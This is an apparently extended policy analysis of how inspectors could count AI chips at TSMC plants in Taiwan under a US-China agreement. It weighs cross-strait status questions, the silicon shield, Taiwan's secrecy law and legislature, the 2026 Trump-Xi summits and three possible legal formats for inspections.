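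Under the International Health Regulations, governments must report dangerous outbreaks, and neither Beijing nor Taipei had to drop its claim about Taiwan's status for the reports to get through. Beijing holds that its membership of the World Health Organization (WHO) extends the regulations to Taiwan, but in 2009 the WHO agreed to deal directly with a contact point in Taipei. Two years later a leaked internal memo showed that the WHO had told its staff to call the island a province of China, and Taiwan's government protested.

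An AI agreement could copy the direct contact but leave out the memo. Beijing would state that its accession covered the whole of China, the other parties would take no position on this, and inspectors would arrange visits directly with Taipei. This works only if Beijing does not demand to see Taiwan's declarations before the inspectors do.

### Taipei's hopes and the silicon shield

Taiwan's government argues that it has earned a place in international bodies by following rules it had no part in writing. An AI agreement would burden Taiwan more than any previous treaty, because the limits would fall on its largest industry. Taipei could reasonably refuse to accept those limits without a say in setting them. It could also see an opportunity, since a coalition that needs TSMC has a stronger reason to include Taiwan than the WHO ever had.

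The counterargument is the "silicon shield", a term the journalist Craig Addison popularised around 2000. The idea is that Taiwan's chip industry helps protect the island from attack, because China would hesitate to start a war that could destroy factories its own economy needs, and the United States would be more likely to defend a country that makes its chips. President Tsai used the term in a 2021 essay in *Foreign Affairs*.

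Sceptics point out that China has other reasons for wanting Taiwan, and that leaders have often gone to war at great economic cost. Chinese demand for TSMC's chips also protects Taiwan less than it did, because American export controls already stop TSMC from selling China its best AI chips. In 2021, two American scholars proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's fabs if China invaded. Others objected that this would frighten Taiwan's friends more than Beijing.

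The American part of the shield became a public dispute in September 2025, when the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested that the United States and Taiwan should each make half of the chips America needs. He argued that Washington could defend Taiwan better if it did not depend on chips from across the Pacific. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said her negotiators had not agreed to such a split and would not. Eric Chu, then chairman of the KMT, also attacked the proposal as a threat to the shield.

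An AI agreement could weaken or strengthen the shield. If the parties moved packaging to Arizona to give inspectors easier access, America would need Taiwan less. A cap on production would also reduce the shield's economic value. But if inspectors stayed in Taiwan, China and the United States would both rely on the fabs remaining open, intact and under a government that admitted inspectors, because an invasion would end their best evidence about each other's chips. Beijing might care more about its other aims than about keeping that evidence, but Taiwan could still insist that the inspected work stay on the island.

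Pollsters ask Taiwanese people about sovereignty more regularly than about fabs. In surveys by National Chengchi University's Election Study Center, more than four in five people favour keeping the status quo, at least for now, and very few want unification soon. These results suggest that voters would reject any arrangement that appeared to give China authority over TSMC. They are much weaker evidence of whether voters would accept neutral inspectors, or of how many jobs they would give up to limit AI.

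### Company secrets and Chinese inspectors

In 2021 the US Commerce Department asked chip companies for data on their orders and inventories to help explain a worldwide shortage. TSMC responded but said it had disclosed no customer-specific information. Inspectors who needed customers' order sizes to account for chips would therefore be asking for information that TSMC withheld even from Washington.

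Taiwan's law is strict too. Since 2022, anyone who passes core technologies abroad has faced up to 12 years in prison. In August 2025, prosecutors used the law against people accused of taking secrets about TSMC's two-nanometre process for Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment maker. Taiwan's legislature would probably have to amend the law before foreign inspectors could take notes in a fab without risking prosecution.

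A request to admit Chinese inspectors would be the hardest to meet. China would be reluctant to trust a count made only by Americans, but Taipei would see Chinese officials in a fab as a security and commercial risk. The inspectors would also need Taiwan's permission to enter, and might refuse to apply for it in a form that implied Taiwan was a separate country.

The parties could give China confidence without sending its nationals. A method from arms control research would work like this at a packaging plant:

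1. The inspecting body buys pairs of identical cameras and scanners for the doors.
2. Chinese experts pick one device from each pair at random. Technicians from a third country install it in Taiwan.
3. The Chinese experts take the other device home and dismantle it to look for hidden functions.
4. Each installed device signs its daily count with a digital key, so that China can check that nobody has altered the total.

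Anyone trying to plant a rigged scanner would have a one in two chance of being caught with each pair. After ten pairs, the chance of escaping detection would be 1 in 1,024. The method would not detect tampering after installation, so the devices would need seals, and inspectors from countries that both Taipei and Beijing accepted would have to check them.

### Differences in Taiwan's legislature

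President Lai Ching-te belongs to the DPP, but no party has had a majority in the legislature since the 2024 election. A law admitting inspectors would therefore need votes from the KMT or the smaller Taiwan People's Party.

The KMT is more willing than the DPP to deal with Beijing. After the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, KMT vice chairman Hsiao Hsu-tsen called for cross-strait dialogue instead of confrontation. DPP legislator Lin Chu-yin said her party wanted exchanges on equal and dignified terms. Both remarks appeared in Global Times, a Beijing newspaper that chose its quotations to embarrass the DPP, but they match the parties' usual positions.

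The KMT might therefore accept a channel between the nominally private bodies that signed the 2011 nuclear safety agreement. The DPP would resist this and would probably prefer an agreement with the United States. The two parties are closer on protecting TSMC, as their reactions to Lutnick showed.

Even a government with a legislative majority might fail to get a chip agreement through. In 2014 the KMT controlled the presidency and the legislature and tried to push through an agreement with Beijing on trade in services. Students occupied the legislature for more than three weeks, and the agreement never took effect. Taipei would therefore need time to explain a chip agreement to the public, and would find it hard to defend one that Washington and Beijing had already settled.

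### Washington as sponsor and customer

The United States would be the natural sponsor. It already backs the nuclear safeguards agreement, and Taiwan depends on it for weapons. Washington's best argument is that only it can give all sides what they want. It can offer Taipei security and trade, and it can offer Beijing limits on the American companies that buy most of TSMC's AI chips.

But in the nuclear agreement, the United States was the sponsor and was checking what Taiwan did with American material. In a chip agreement, the sponsor would also be TSMC's largest market, and China would mainly want to know whether American companies were taking more than their share. The United States also wants more fabs on its own soil, so Taipei would have reason to check whether each American proposal made production slower or more expensive in Taiwan than in Arizona.

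American policy also limits how hard Washington should push Taipei. One of the six assurances the Reagan administration gave Taiwan in 1982 was that it would not pressure Taipei to negotiate with Beijing. An American demand that Taiwan agree on terms with Chinese inspectors might break that assurance, so it would be harder to defend than a demand that Taiwan admit inspectors from an international body.

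The wider fear in Taipei is that Washington would trade away support for Taiwan to get an agreement on AI. *Xi Jinping pushes Trump to 'oppose' Taiwan independence in rare call* (Gan and Jiang, 2026) reports that Xi urged President Trump at the White House in September 2026 to "oppose" Taiwan's independence. The United States usually says that it does "not support" independence, which leaves the outcome to the two sides. Jennifer Welch, a former White House official, told Gan and Jiang that Beijing would use any change in wording to weaken Taiwan's confidence in American support.

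### The summits and the AI dialogue of 2026

That year, Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. The first two meetings produced a framework for cutting tariffs, a trade truce lasting until 10 January 2027 and a promise to communicate better about AI risks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

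After the September visit, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry counts an earlier session, held during the September trade talks, as the first. Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led that session.

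The two sides then set the next session for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網. It is unclear whether it took place. 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists three subjects that Chinese sources expected it to cover: common definitions of serious risk, rules for reporting incidents such as a model escaping control, and a wider role for other countries. Neither chip production nor Taiwan was among them.

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi told Trump to do the "right thing" on Taiwan, and Xinhua reported that Trump said the United States did not support Taiwan's independence. Hours earlier, Taipei had said that Taiwan was not the focus of the talks, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026). On 20 November Chiu Chui-cheng, head of Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council, said that the account of Trump's words appeared to be untrue and that Washington should explain.

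If Trump did say that the US does not support Taiwan independence, he was repeating old policy, as IBTimes UK's *Trump Says US Does Not Support Taiwan Independence* points out. The statement is therefore weak evidence that he was trading Taiwan for something else. Dan Wang, an analyst at the Eurasia Group quoted in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), still counted the American stance on Taiwan among China's gains from the year's summits.

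It is less certain whether the leaders discussed chips. Beijing's account of the meeting does not mention chip controls, although a new American rule on them took effect the same day. Trump said they had talked about AI, trade and oil.

The two governments therefore handled Taiwan, chips and AI risk largely as separate subjects. An agreement to inspect TSMC would force them to discuss all three together. Holding the dialogue within the trade talks might make that easier, because Bessent and He already deal with both AI and export controls. But discussing them together would also give China an obvious opportunity to ask the United States to change its wording on Taiwan in return for limits on AI.

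Most outside experts expected little more from the dialogue. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship could support.

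### Three ways to arrange inspections

If Washington and Beijing agreed to limit AI chips and wanted inspectors at TSMC, they could use an agreement between AIT and TECRO, a contract between the inspecting body and the company, or parallel statements by the two governments.

| | AIT and TECRO agreement | Contract with TSMC | Parallel statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | AIT and TECRO, and perhaps the inspecting body | The inspecting body and TSMC | Nobody: each government publishes its own text |
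| Who inspects | American officials, or the inspecting body | The inspecting body | Whoever Taipei agrees to admit |
| What Beijing concedes | Tolerating an agreement that it considers official | Letting a Taiwanese company deal directly with the body | Saying publicly that it does not object |
| What Taipei concedes | Access to plants, and possibly limits on output | Having no signature of its own on the main document | Letting two other governments set the outline |
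| What Washington concedes | Sharing the results with China | Giving up control of the inspections | Limiting its own companies' purchases |

An agreement between AIT and TECRO would be the most familiar option for Taipei and Washington, and it could bind Taiwan's government to pass the necessary laws. Beijing would protest, as it did over the 2023 trade agreement, but it has not stopped such agreements before. Its real objection would be that the United States was supervising its own supplier. The drafters could answer this objection by requiring inspectors to send each result to Beijing and Washington at the same time, leaving out TSMC's yields and customers' names.

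A contract with TSMC avoids the question of Taiwan's statehood, because international organisations routinely sign contracts with companies. TSMC would have a reason to sign if the parties allowed their companies to buy AI chips only from certified plants. Beijing could describe the contract as ordinary business. Taipei would still have to issue visas and change its secrecy law, so it would have a veto in practice. Other packaging companies, Micron's memory plants in Taiwan and the factories that assemble servers would each need their own contracts.

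A government can override a contract. If a future president of Taiwan ordered TSMC to turn the inspectors away, the company would have to obey, and the inspecting body could claim only damages. The government is also one of TSMC's largest shareholders, with about 6 percent, so a claim that the company had acted alone would be unconvincing.

Parallel statements would require the smallest concession from Beijing. The United States and China did something similar in the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, in which each set out its own view of Taiwan and the United States said it did not challenge China's. Washington could now declare that American companies would buy chips only from inspected plants. Beijing could declare that inspections in Taiwan did not affect its position on the island's status, so it did not object to them. Taipei could publish its own commitment on the same day.

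The talks in Shenzhen show how unreliable such statements can be without an agreed text. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in major military decisions involving AI, but no written statement from the talks included this. Taipei also disputed Xinhua's account of Trump's words on Taiwan. An arrangement for inspectors would need wording that all three capitals had seen in advance.

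The differences become clearer if something goes wrong. Suppose that the count at a TSMC packaging plant in Taichung is 4,200 chips short.

- **Under the agreement between AIT and TECRO**, AIT asks TECRO for an explanation, and Washington can threaten to stop sales of equipment. If American companies might have received the chips, China will doubt that Washington is trying very hard to find them.
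- **Under the contract**, the inspecting body demands the records that TSMC promised to open. If TSMC refuses, the body can withdraw the plant's certificate. It might hesitate, because Nvidia would then lose part of its supply, so the contract should allow it to suspend one production line at a time.
- **Under the statements alone**, nobody has a duty to explain anything. Each government would rely on its own intelligence and might suspect the other of taking the chips.

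The parties could combine the formulas. A contract would give inspectors daily access, an agreement between AIT and TECRO would commit Taiwan's government not to interfere, and Beijing would state that it did not object. This would take longer to negotiate, but no government would have to sign or say anything it could not defend at home. Washington would still have to make the largest material concession, because the limits would mainly bind American companies.

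### What greater alarm might change

Judging by their public positions in 2026, the three governments are unlikely to accept any of these arrangements. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA. Beijing rejects official dealings with Taipei, which does not accept Beijing's authority.

Positions on AI may be less fixed than those on sovereignty. Trump also said that week that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence. She is only one legislator, and in the opposition party, but her demand is close to the MIRI draft agreement's proposal.

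The best evidence of what Beijing might accept in an emergency is its response to Taiwan's 2003 outbreak of SARS, a deadly respiratory disease. Taiwan reported its first cases in March. The WHO had had no official contact with the island for about three decades, but in early May, after Beijing agreed, it sent two experts there. Later that month, China again kept Taiwan out of the World Health Assembly. It did the same during the far worse Covid-19 pandemic, although many governments asked for Taiwan to be admitted.

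Alarm therefore led to expert visits to Taiwan but did not gain Taiwan any status. If Beijing reacted to an AI emergency in the same way, it might accept inspectors at TSMC fairly quickly while refusing to let Taipei sign anything or vote. It would then accept a contract with TSMC more readily than a clause treating Taiwan as a party.

Other emergencies have produced quick agreements on reporting and slower ones on limits. Governments adopted a convention on notifying each other of nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, but it did not require any country to close a reactor. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 is similar. Limits with inspections usually require more than an emergency. Soviet leaders treated foreign inspectors as spies for most of the Cold War, but accepted them in the 1987 missile treaty, after Mikhail Gorbachev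 came to power with different aims.

An emergency would probably make it easier for Taipei to justify counting chips at the factory doors and handing over rejected chips. It would do less to make Chinese inspectors acceptable, because Taipei would still fear Beijing. A long-term cap on TSMC's output would also remain difficult unless other governments offered compensation or firmer security guarantees.

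Alarm could also make agreement harder. A government that believed its rival was months away from superintelligence might try to secure TSMC's chips for itself, or to stop the other side from getting them. WHO experts arrived about seven weeks after Taiwan's first SARS cases, but a prohibited training run on a few thousand diverted chips could finish within days. If governments waited for an emergency to settle the legal form of inspections, they would probably be too late to stop the first run.
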